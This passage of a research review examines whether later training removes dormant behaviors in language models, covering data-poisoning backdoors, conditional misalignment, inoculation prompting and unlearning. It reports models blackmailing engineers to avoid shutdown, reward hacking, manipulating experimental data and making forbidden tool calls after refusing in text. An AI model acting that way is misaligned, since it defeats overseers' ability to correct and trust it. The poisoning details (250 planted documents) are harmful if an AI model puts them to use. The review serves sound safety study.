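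Results for the other backdoors were less complete. The poetry backdoor in the Llama model still worked on 15.2% of triggered articles, and on 30.1% of articles from another news source. The method also needs triggered examples to train the switches, so in this form it can locate a backdoor only if the developer already knows the trigger. The experiment is evidence of how concentrated a dormant behavior can be, not of whether ordinary training would find it.

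Yu and colleagues' own neuron counts cast doubt on their conclusion that backdoor circuits are structurally separate from the circuits behind general abilities. They looked for a set of neurons that could produce the refusal backdoor without the rest of the network. In the Llama model, this set held about 1.7% of all neurons, and the neurons from it that remained in the cleaned network came to 1.70% of the total. In the Qwen model, the two figures were 6.8% and 6.75%. Nearly all the neurons that could run the backdoor were therefore still in place after it had stopped working. The cut seems to have broken a connection that the behavior needed while leaving most of its parts in the model. The counts don't show whether general abilities use those parts too.

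Fine-tuning removed the refusal backdoor as well. Yu and colleagues adjusted only the weights in the circuit they had identified, about 2% of the Llama model's total, and the backdoor's success rate fell to 0.0%. Standard fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, did equally well without knowledge of the circuit. Yu and colleagues describe the training data as clean. If it contained no triggers, this case is like the face network, where ordinary training erased a behavior that it never activated.

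### Billions of tokens of clean text

These fine-tuning runs were short compared with pretraining, so they don't show what much longer training on clean data would do. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on as many as 260 billion tokens of text, mixing in a fixed number of documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

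With 250 planted documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, and with 100 it worked at none. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training tokens. If clean text weakened the behavior in proportion to its quantity, the larger models should have needed many more planted documents. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues point out, which may have offset some of the dilution.

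That experiment mixed planted and clean text throughout training. In another, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights from halfway through its original run. They trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger, until it did so on nearly every triggered prompt. They then trained it on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens at their batch size. That is about a thousand times as many tokens as in a fine-tuning dataset of a few million.

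The success rate declined slowly. Souly and colleagues followed three models that had learned the backdoor from different mixtures of planted and clean text. All three began near 100% and declined along different paths. One model's success rate dropped faster than another's early on but was higher after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, they draw no conclusions about why the paths differed.

Souly and colleagues also planted the same behavior close to the end of pretraining and ran the remaining steps on clean text. The success rate fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Under such a decline, steps 100 to 1,000 remove about as much as steps 10 to 100. Weight decay alone would instead halve an unused weight over every fixed number of steps. The logarithmic decline suggests that training on clean text quickly changes the parts of the behavior that overlap with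 ordinary prediction, leaving less and less that it can change. They did not test this explanation.

The same test included phrases that resembled the trigger. Right after the planting, some of these also made the model switch to German. Training on clean text corrected most of these mistakes quickly but weakened the response to the exact trigger slowly, so the behavior narrowed to its trigger faster than it faded. Benchmark scores did not reveal the backdoor either. On eight standard tests, the model with the backdoor scored within one percentage point of the model without it.

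Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of ordinary training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the backdoor's success rate, which depended mainly on the number of triggered examples. They still think continued clean training may eventually remove backdoors in some settings.

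### Safety training and other further training

Safety training uses far less text than pretraining but aims more directly at how a model answers people. The evidence on whether it removes backdoors is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that further supervised training removed the backdoors from their pretrained models, though they do not call this a realistic test of safety training. They also cite a 2024 study by Yiming Zhang and others, who planted several kinds of backdoor during pretraining. After safety training, the backdoors that made the models comply with harmful requests had mostly disappeared, but those that made them produce gibberish survived both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization.

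The difference could come from how much safety training overlaps with the backdoored behavior. Safety training teaches the model to refuse many harmful requests, so it changes weights that a backdoor for harmful compliance depends on. It doesn't specifically train the model to change its response to a phrase that triggers gibberish.

Anthropic's 2024 study of planted conditional behaviors found that they could survive standard safety training, particularly in larger models. Souly and colleagues note that this study used more realistic safety training than theirs, but planted the behaviors after pretraining. They call the evidence on persistence inconclusive, and such differences make the studies hard to compare.

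*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which safety training worked better. The models misbehaved when the prompt contained news headlines from after their training data ended. Further training on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers was effective against these backdoors but worked poorly against those with simpler triggers. The advantage was smaller in the larger model tested.

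The nature of the trigger may explain this result. A fixed phrase is either in the prompt or not, but a model has to judge whether a headline describes a future event, using general knowledge and reading skills that safety training also uses and changes. The model will probably also misjudge some ordinary training prompts and show the planted behavior, which gradient descent can then correct. An AI that waited for evidence that its developers had released it would have to make a similar judgment. The study is therefore stronger evidence for optimism about such an AI than password experiments are for pessimism, but the effect was weaker in the larger model, which limits that optimism.

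Results for other kinds of model are also mixed. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes backdoors triggered by one person's voice. In Whisper-medium, a speech recognition model, fine-tuning on clean recordings from one dataset reduced the backdoor's success rate to at most 2.3%. Recordings from another dataset reduced it to 0.0%, whether or not they included the target speaker. Every recording contains a voice, so the parts of the model that tell voices apart presumably run on every input and would be exposed to training even when the target speaker is absent. In multimodal setups, which combine speech with other kinds of data, fine-tuning on clean recordings lowered the average success rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%.

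*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) concerns language models that answer questions by searching for documents. Fine-tuning on clean data for 5 to 30 passes did not consistently restore the quality of answers to triggered questions. Pruning 30% of the model first, using Liu and colleagues' method, did not solve the problem either. Throughout these runs, the models answered clean questions much better than triggered ones.

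Clean training sometimes erases a backdoor by itself, so tests of other defenses need to separate the defense's effect from ordinary forgetting. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) trains a control model on the same kind of text without any triggers. The control measures how much of a backdoor would have faded without the defense.

Training on a different trigger can also disturb an existing backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments on language model agents. The experimenters planted a second backdoor with a known trigger and a harmless response, without using the original trigger. This erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and none survived when the two triggers were of the same type. Training the models to drop the second backdoor then removed almost all the remaining original backdoors. The two triggers presumably share some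 of the weights that detect them, so changing the response to one changes the response to the other. However, this training data was not clean, and the method is closer to defenses that search for unknown triggers than to ordinary safety training.

### From planted behaviors to unplanted ones

Belrose and Pope's claim that training dismantles unwanted circuitry does not hold as a general rule. The traffic sign detector and the Pythia model each had an unwanted behavior that remained, in a weakened form, after further training on clean data. It doesn't matter here that someone planted the behavior, because an update under plain gradient descent depends only on the current weights and inputs. Two networks with identical weights therefore change identically on the same inputs, whether an attacker or ordinary training produced those weights.

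A defender of Belrose and Pope can accept these results and still deny that they are a reason to expect hidden goals. The experimenters trained their models on triggered inputs, and without those inputs gradient descent could not have built the response directly. They also chose behaviors that appeared reliably with the trigger and stayed hidden without it, and there is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce such a clean separation. On this view, the experiments are informative about whether a planted backdoor survives retraining, but not about how often ordinary training produces similar hidden behaviors.

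The result with 250 documents weakens this defense for simple behaviors. If so few documents can tie a trigger to a response in a training set of 260 billion tokens, an accidental pattern of similar size might do the same. For example, a few hundred pages from one faulty website might have garbled text after an unusual footer, and a model could learn to produce garbled text whenever the footer appeared. Developers would be unlikely to include that footer in their safety training. But Souly and colleagues tested only simple responses, namely gibberish, a change of language and compliance with requests the model would otherwise refuse. They did not establish whether more complex behaviors need more data. A hidden goal would have to guide the model's conduct in many different situations, and no accidental pattern in a few hundred documents is known to have taught a model to do that.

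Planted backdoors may also be a poor guide to how long an unplanted behavior would last. A hidden goal would probably depend on general abilities such as planning and judging the model's situation. Training constantly changes the weights behind those abilities, so the goal would have more chances than a password backdoor to be changed indirectly, and the model would have more chances to misjudge its situation and expose the goal. But training also maintains those abilities, so the goal would not decay through disuse as a separate circuit might. The results above don't settle which effect would be larger, because the best evidence of easy removal comes from a future-event trigger and a voice trigger, and none of the planted behaviors was a goal.

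A single backdoor that survives retraining is enough to refute the claim that further training will certainly remove a dormant behavior. The claim that trained models probably contain dangerous dormant behaviors requires an estimate of how often such behaviors arise, and experiments on planted backdoors can't provide one because the experimenters decide how many to plant. Better evidence for this claim would come from models that learned to misbehave only in certain contexts without anyone planting a trigger.

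## Misconduct that safety training removes in one context and leaves in another

Fine-tuning can give a language model a trigger that nobody designed. The clearest cases come from research on emergent misalignment, the spread of misconduct from narrow training to unrelated subjects. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that introduced the term. In 2025, Jan Betley and a partly different team fine-tuned language models on programming requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. Afterward the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

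Betley's team also trained some comparison models on secure code and others on the same flawed code, but with requests that gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class. Neither group became broadly misaligned on the team's tests. The team suggested that training on flawed code causes broad misalignment only when bad intentions are the natural explanation for the code.

The data contained only programming tasks, yet the updates changed how the models answered questions about health and history. Training on one kind of task can therefore change behavior on very different ones, as the formula for overlapping gradients allows, but here the changes were harmful and unintended. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, about 20% of answers to ordinary prompts were misaligned, compared with 65% of answers to prompts that resembled coding tasks.

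### Mixing bad examples with ordinary ones

An obvious remedy is to add good examples to the training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat answers, then sampled 100 answers from each model to each of eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" They asked the same questions again with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that told the model to fill in a template and return its answer as a Python string. This format resembled the insecure code examples.

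| Share of insecure code | System prompt | GPT-4o, misaligned answers | GPT-4.1, misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mix up to 90% | None | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| 20% | Coding template | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Coding template | 25.0% | 43.3% |

A developer who asked only the ordinary questions would have found almost nothing wrong with a model trained on data that was 90% insecure code. With the coding template, cutting that share to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate of misconduct by less than three percentage points. Some misconduct remained when insecure code was only 5% of the data.

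Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment: misbehavior that appears only when the input resembles the context in which the model learned it. Some irregular patterns don't show up in the averages. For example, on a question that offered to grant the model one wish, misconduct did not rise steadily with the share of insecure code. The differences held up when the researchers trained six models at each of three shares to check whether they were due to chance.

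They also built a dataset of recipes in which the fish dishes contained poisonous ingredients and the other dishes did not. After training on a mix with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the researchers gave the questions a maritime setting, 4.3% of its answers about making a quick buck in the maritime industry were misaligned, as were 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip. This dataset is closer to a planted backdoor, because the researchers deliberately tied the poison to fish, though they did not train the model to give bad advice on other maritime topics.

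A model with two weights shows how mixing could produce this pattern. Let the tendency to misbehave be

f = b + c·s

where s is 1 if the request resembles the coding data and 0 if it resembles ordinary chat. The weight b acts everywhere, and c acts only in the coding context. Both start at 0. Suppose that insecure code calls for f = 1, that benign chat calls for f = 0, and that the loss is the squared error.

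- Training on insecure code alone changes both weights equally until each is 0.5. The tendency is then 1 on coding requests and 0.5 in chat, which is a crude version of emergent misalignment.
- Training on a mixture ends at b = 0 and c = 1. The tendency is 0 in chat and still 1 on coding requests.
- Training on insecure code and then on chat moves b from 0.5 to 0 but gives c no gradient. The tendency on coding requests falls from 1 to 0.5.

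The same arithmetic explains why the rat's response returned in the room where it first learned it. Dubiński and colleagues offer a similar explanation without the arithmetic. They suggest that a model lowers its training loss partly by changing its behavior everywhere and partly by learning habits tied to a context, and that remedies work mainly on the general changes.

In a mixture, the insecure examples are present throughout training, so writing insecure code keeps lowering the loss. Mixing therefore shows how a context-bound behavior can form, but testing whether later training would correct it requires removing the insecure examples.

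### Ordinary training after the bad examples

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. With the coding template, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for GPT-4o without fine-tuning. That is about ten of 2,400 answers, from eight questions answered 100 times in each of three training runs.

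The misconduct barely survived the benign training. The rate with the template was presumably much higher beforehand, since even the models trained on one-fifth insecure code reached 22.3%. Training on helpful answers to ordinary chat requests removed nearly all the misconduct in the coding context. The two-weight model predicts that half would remain, so it understates how much the two contexts share. In a large network, the weights behind misconduct on coding prompts evidently overlap considerably with those that chat training changes.

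This is one of the better results for Belrose and Pope's side, although it concerns a model that learned its misconduct in a short fine-tuning run. A rate of 0.41% might still matter for a model that answers millions of requests, and a tester who did not know about the insecure code would have no reason to try a Python template.

### Telling the model that the behavior is allowed

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the prompts of the bad training examples that makes the behavior look permitted or expected, then leave it out when people use the model. The aim is for the model to associate the behavior with the instruction instead of learning it as a general habit. In the two-weight model, the instruction would be a feature like s, and its weight would take some of the credit that would otherwise go to b.

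Inoculation adds an instruction to the prompt during training, and that instruction can become a trigger for the behavior it was meant to suppress. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 models on 90 answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, all requested in a distinctive format, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers when the question used that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested with no system prompt, four of these models never claimed to be Hitler and three did so in at most 1% of answers. With the training prompt restored, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked, higher than in the models trained without inoculation.

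Other prompts also triggered the Hitler persona, including one with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A prompt to be funny when roleplaying produced it in 90% of answers from some models and in none from others, although the models differed only in their random training seed. A second inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the twentieth century, left much narrower triggers. Dubiński and colleagues therefore treat these figures as examples of what can happen, not as typical rates.

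In the insecure code experiment, the inoculation prompt described GPT-4.1 as a malicious, evil assistant. Models trained with this prompt later misbehaved under system prompts as innocent as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Their misalignment reached 31% under some prompts. The same prompts did not cause misbehavior in the original model or in models trained on secure code.

Betley's educational dataset, which had looked harmless in 2025, produced a similar result. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but an average of 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question mentioned preparing material for a class and stated a legitimate purpose. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

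One of two changes that made inoculation work better was training the model on answers it had written itself under the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When tested with the exact training prompt, it gave misaligned answers to the standard questions in 11.6% of cases after training on its own wrong answers and in 21.6% after training on another model's. Models trained on their own answers showed no misalignment with similar or opposite prompts. The method helped DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, but not Qwen3-32B.

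The other change, including written reasoning in the training examples, lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4% to 3.1% under the exact training prompt. Much of the drop seems to have come from something other than the reasoning, because the rate fell to 6.3% even when the researchers deleted the reasoning from the same answers.

### Misconduct that began with reward hacking

These experiments used short supervised fine-tuning runs. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the problem in a more realistic setting, and Dubiński and colleagues summarize the results. The models had learned reward hacking during reinforcement learning, earning reward by exploiting flaws in how the training tasks were graded. As with insecure code, this narrow misconduct led to other kinds of misconduct.

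MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models were tested as agents, which act through tools over several steps. The agent tests included realistic sessions with Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code. The researchers called this context-dependent misalignment.

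This is stronger evidence against reliable correction than the 0.41% left in the coding experiment, because nobody planted a trigger and the safety training was of a kind that developers use. But 70% is a maximum, and other agent tests may have shown much more improvement. The two experiments differ in the models, the amount of training and the original misconduct, so comparing them doesn't show why chat training worked so much better in the coding experiment. One possible reason is that a Python template changes only the format of an answer, whereas an agent reads files, runs commands and makes a series of decisions, which may depend on weights that chat training changes less.

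MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with inoculation during reinforcement learning. Telling the models that reward hacking was acceptable reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude, its family of language models. A cheaper variant, in which the researchers rewrote old transcripts to include the permission and fine-tuned a model on them, worked less well. Misalignment still appeared, especially on agent tests.

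Dubiński and colleagues suggest why inoculation worked better at Anthropic than in their own, smaller experiments. Anthropic used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers, and its models reasoned in writing throughout. Training on a model's own answers and written reasoning both helped in the smaller experiments. Reward hacking may also be less closely associated with evil in pretraining text than a Hitler persona is. But MacDiarmid and colleagues ran their tests without the inoculation prompt, and Dubiński and colleagues found the most misconduct when they put the training prompt back. The 75% to 90% reduction therefore measures conduct under ordinary prompts, and the models might behave worse under prompts that resemble the training prompt.

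### Refusing in words and complying in action

Similar gaps appear in released models. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested five open models on requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote each harmful request in a chat version and in versions that gave the model tools for actions such as making a wire transfer or changing a student's grade. A program checked every tool call against 20 forbidden actions.

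Qwen3-14B refused 75% of the harmful requests in chat, but when it had tools, it made a forbidden tool call on 52% of the requests it had refused. Command R 7B had the lowest rate of the five models, 10%, but it seldom used tools. It made a call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

Gupta and colleagues also used chat prompts to find the direction in each model's internal values that best separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and took the signal along it as a measure of the tendency to refuse. This signal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no call. Part of what a model uses to refuse in chat therefore also affects its actions,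 which would let chat training influence agents, but the signal accounts for only some of the gap in safety between chat and tool use.

Some models refuse a harmful request in text while carrying it out through a tool call in the same response. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found this in all six models they tested, and counted 219 such cases even when system prompts stressed safety.

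Developers may have trained these models to refuse only in text, but neither study varied the safety training, so the difference could have other causes. In Gupta and colleagues' test, for example, the chat and tool versions of a request were also worded differently, because the tool versions named the tools to use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a more direct experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned open models on refusals written as plain text. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the models also became less willing to make harmful tool calls and still handled harmless requests. With the same recipe, Qwen2.5-7B repeated tool-call tokens, while Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped using tools even for harmless requests. The experiment was a pilot with one run per setting, so it provides evidence that refusals can carry over to tool calls, but only weak evidence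 of how often they do.

Rates of misconduct can differ widely even between two similar agent tasks. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave 12 recent models 40 tasks in which honest work would miss a performance target. Two of the tasks required checking whether experimental data met a statistical threshold and reporting the result. Models manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. Across all tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 never broke the rules and Grok 4.20 did so in 62.8% of runs.

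When asked later to judge their own misconduct, most of the models recognized at least 80% of it as unethical. The models could therefore often recognize that an action was wrong and still take it. The benchmark shows how much a model's conduct can depend on details that a developer might consider irrelevant. Li and colleagues say that it can't support causal claims about training, so it doesn't show whether the misconduct persisted because safety training had missed those situations.

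### Safety training that lasted

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) provides better evidence on the role of training. The experiments used 144 simulated tasks, most of them legitimate requests with hidden risks. In one, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without giving the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a figure and changed the record. All 19 open models tested scored poorly on safety, including four whose developers had already given them safety training. Plaut suggests that the developers' training may not carry over to complex agent tasks. The models typically erred by acting too soon, which does not imply that they wanted to do harm.

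Plaut then trained the four models for safety on half of the agent tasks, using direct preference optimization, and tested them on the other half. Their safety scores rose sharply. In the case of the diabetes drug, Qwen 2.5 7B now asked for the dose. A second round of training rewarded only helpfulness, and Plaut measured how much of the safety gain was left:

persistence = (safety after both rounds − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

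A value of 1 means the second round did no damage, and 0 means it erased the gain. The average was 0.84. In the opposite order, safety training erased nearly all of the helpfulness gain, with averages of 0.11 and 0.04 at the two settings Plaut tried.

This finding suggests that a behavior can survive later training without being dormant. The helpfulness training used the same kind of agent tasks, so the cautious behavior was active and training could have corrected it, yet it persisted. Plaut guesses that cautious conduct was already close to the best available for helpfulness, which would leave the gradient little to change. Plaut doubts, but has not ruled out, that the helpfulness training was ineffective. The Anthropic result is stronger evidence of dormancy because the same safety training removed misconduct from chat and left much of it in agent tasks.

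### How far a correction travels

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own released models, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The models were acting as agents in fictional scenarios. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. A longer post of the same name, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), considers whether Anthropic's training had encouraged the blackmail or had failed to remove a tendency left over from pretraining.

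Kutasov and colleagues now think gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI characters behave, probably from science fiction. Misconduct was much more common when they gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude, which supports this view. Anthropic also ran a scaled-down version of its safety training on a smaller model, and misconduct decreased only slightly before leveling off. This explanation, a developer's account of its own product, is close to the objection from unreached behavior.

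The repair is harder to reconcile with that objection, because a correction made entirely in chat changed the model's conduct in a very different setting. Kutasov and colleagues wrote a chat dataset in which users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas and the model replies thoughtfully. The model never uses a tool or faces a dilemma of its own in these chats. Training on 3 million tokens of them reduced misconduct from 22% to almost zero on the agent tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

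The content of the replies mattered more than how closely the training scenarios resembled the tests. The researchers had Claude rewrite each reply in the dataset to follow Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Without that step, the same kind of chat data left misconduct at 19%. In another experiment, they trained the model on scenarios very similar to the tests, using about 10,000 of its own transcripts in which it had behaved well. This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, while replies that explained the ethical reasons for refusing reduced it to 3%.

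One possible reason for these differences is the error at the training input, which the overlap formula also includes. A model's own transcripts contain mostly answers to which it already assigns high probability, so the error is small and the weights change little. Dubiński and colleagues filtered the self-written answers in their trivia experiment for this reason, since training a model on an exact sample of its own output produces a negligible gradient. Replies with fuller ethical reasoning differ more from what the model would have written. This would explain why they changed the model more, but not why the change extended to agent tasks. Kutasov and colleagues propose that it did so because the data taught the model principles that it could apply elsewhere.

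Emergent misalignment may have a similar explanation. Training on insecure code with no excuse for it changed models' conduct across contexts, perhaps because such code fits a general disposition to do harm. Training on the same code with a legitimate reason for it changed their conduct much less. If this explanation is right, how far an update reaches depends partly on the simplest explanation for the training examples, and developers can make safety training reach further by choosing examples that one general principle explains. They would still have to guess which principle a model has learned, and they could guess wrong. In the inoculation experiments, researchers offered the models an explanation for the bad behavior, but the models tied it to stray words in the prompt.

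Results on training with documents conflict. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on texts about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI, which lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar test, in which a model was trained on documents about AI systems before the final stages of its training. Documents about misaligned AI made the model worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. On more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AI. The two studies used different models, documents and tests, and neither result explains the other.

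Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test. This is weaker evidence than the experiments above, because later models may have read about the test during pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published its 2025 research. They also trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training.

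## Unlearned knowledge that returns after brief retraining

In the experiments described so far, unwanted behavior survived on inputs that later training missed or barely touched. Unlearning is a harder test of gradient descent because developers train the model specifically to lose particular knowledge or abilities while keeping the rest. A company might need it when someone asks it to delete their private data, as European law allows, or when a model has learned facts that could help a person build a weapon. Retraining a large model from scratch without that data would usually cost too much, so researchers adjust the finished model instead.

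The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, trains the model to increase its loss on the forget set, the data it should forget. Other methods train the model to prefer a refusal, or push its activations on the forget set toward a random pattern. Most methods also train on a retain set of other material to protect the model's remaining abilities. Many of them reduce accuracy on the forget set to chance, but accuracy only measures the model's answers, and the knowledge may still be in the weights.

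### The comparison that a relearning test needs

In a relearning test, researchers briefly retrain an unlearned model and measure how fast the removed knowledge returns. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, justify the test by analogy with pretraining. A model pretrained on relevant data learns a new task faster than one with random weights, even if both start with the same accuracy, so learning speed can reveal knowledge that accuracy does not. They add up the model's remaining error over the course of relearning:

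delay = sum over steps of (error at that step − final error)

Two models can both start with an error of 0.5 and end at 0 but have different delays, where delay is the sum of the errors before reaching 0. A model with errors of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a delay of 0.8, while a model with errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 has a delay of 1.5. The first model presumably kept more of the knowledge it needed.

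Relearning speed alone can mislead, because any relevant knowledge speeds up learning, including knowledge the model was meant to keep. A model that knows a lot of biology will learn about a particular virus quickly even if it has never read about that virus. The test therefore needs a reference model, trained in the same way on everything except the forget set. If the unlearned model relearns faster than the reference model, it probably kept something from the forget set.

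Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 187 works, define unlearning by this comparison. Training involves random choices, so each procedure produces a range of possible weights. For any set S of possible weights, they require

Pr[unlearned weights in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[reference weights in S] + ζ

and the same with the two models exchanged. The constants ε and ζ say how much difference is acceptable, and when both are zero the two procedures are statistically identical. Zhang and colleagues add that a test of the model in its present state is not enough, because the knowledge may reappear after a small change to the weights. When they tried to recover a forgotten class of images in a small test, every unlearning method except plain fine-tuning departed significantly from the retrained reference.

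In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers forget particular training examples, which reduced accuracy on those examples to about 50%. They then trained the classifiers further on only the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten examples, and accuracy on the forgotten examples rose to nearly 100%. A classifier trained from scratch without those examples stayed at 50%, so the additional accuracy must have come from information left in the unlearned model's weights.

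### How training can hide what it was meant to delete

A network with three weights shows how this can happen. It answers two questions with

f₁ = g·a₁ and f₂ = g·a₂

where a₁ and a₂ each store a fact, and g, which both answers share, controls whether the network expresses them. All three weights start at 1, and an output of 1 stands for the right answer. Unlearning trains both outputs toward 0 with half the squared error as the loss. The gradient for a₁ is f₁·g, and the gradient for g is f₁·a₁ + f₂·a₂. At the start, these are 1 and 2, so g falls twice as fast as either fact weight. With small steps, training ends with g at 0 and with a₁ and a₂ both at about 0.71. The network now gives neither answer, but most of each stored value remains. Because g is 0, the gradients for a₁ and a₂ are now 0 too, and further unlearning leaves them unchanged.

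When the network is retrained on only the first question, gradient descent brings f₁ back to 1 by raising g to 0.88 and a₁ to 1.13. The second output also rises, to 0.62. A reference network that never learned either fact, with a₁ = a₂ = 0 and g = 1, can also learn the first answer, but its second output stays at 0.

Unlike the weights behind a dormant backdoor, the fact weights did receive a gradient, because the training data included the exact questions. Unlearning reduced a₁ and a₂ but did not set them to 0, as deletion would have. It reduced their shared control faster, so the facts became a blocked computation, which cannot affect the output. Adding inputs to the training data would not help, because none were missing. Knowledge can therefore persist either because training never reached it or because training blocked it without deleting it.

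Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, found signs that unlearning can hide knowledge in language models instead of deleting it. They measured each neuron's contribution to a known answer by multiplying the neuron's value by the rate at which the answer's probability changes with it. Positive contributions support the answer, so they should shrink if unlearning deletes the knowledge. After they used common methods to unlearn facts about celebrities in the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, the negative contributions usually grew more than the positive ones shrank. They conclude that unlearning recruited neurons to suppress the answers and left much of the knowledge in place.

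They then retrained the models and tested them on forgotten facts that were not in the retraining data. Llama's accuracy on the forget set was 92% before unlearning and 0% after it. Retraining on a tenth of the forget set raised accuracy on the rest to between 18% and 68%, depending on the unlearning method. Retraining on 1,000 general instructions unrelated to the celebrities raised it to between 14% and 33%. Yang and colleagues treat 33% as the level of random guessing on these questions. A model could reach that level just by becoming less consistently wrong, so the results from general instructions are weak evidence that the facts returned. Only two of the 12 combinations of model and standard method exceeded one third after retraining on general instructions, and the highest was Qwen 2.5 after gradient ascent, at 64%.

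Signs of hidden content can also appear without retraining the whole model. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal values to test what information they contain. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports ten results for an unlearning method called DELETE. The model's accuracy on the forgotten class of images was between 0% and 28%, while a linear probe's accuracy was between 76% and 98%. A probe needs the same reference model as a relearning test, because a network that never saw pictures of cats may still have features for fur and ears that let a probe pick out cats.

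*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) cites a 2025 study which found that rounding a model's weights to fewer digits to save memory can also restore supposedly unlearned knowledge. Rounding adds no training data, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights. The result suggests that unlearning had changed some weights by amounts small enough for rounding to erase.

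### Why some changes reverse quickly

A language model turns each token into thousands of internal numbers, and some combinations of those numbers vary much more from token to token than others. Principal component analysis finds these combinations, called directions, and ranks them by variance. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Llama-3.1-8B as the model processed text from the forget set. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variance. Gradient ascent mostly changed the model's internal values along those few directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along the minor directions.

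Their theory explains the difference with a formula. After T steps of relearning, the share of the change along a direction that has been reversed is approximately

1 − exp(−c·σ²·T)

where σ² is the variance along that direction and c is a positive constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only 2.3% of the change along the second, and reaching 90% there would take 100 times as many steps. The derivation relies on the simplification that Jacot and colleagues studied, in which the overlap between gradients stays constant. It also assumes that the relearning data vary along the same dominant directions as the forget set.

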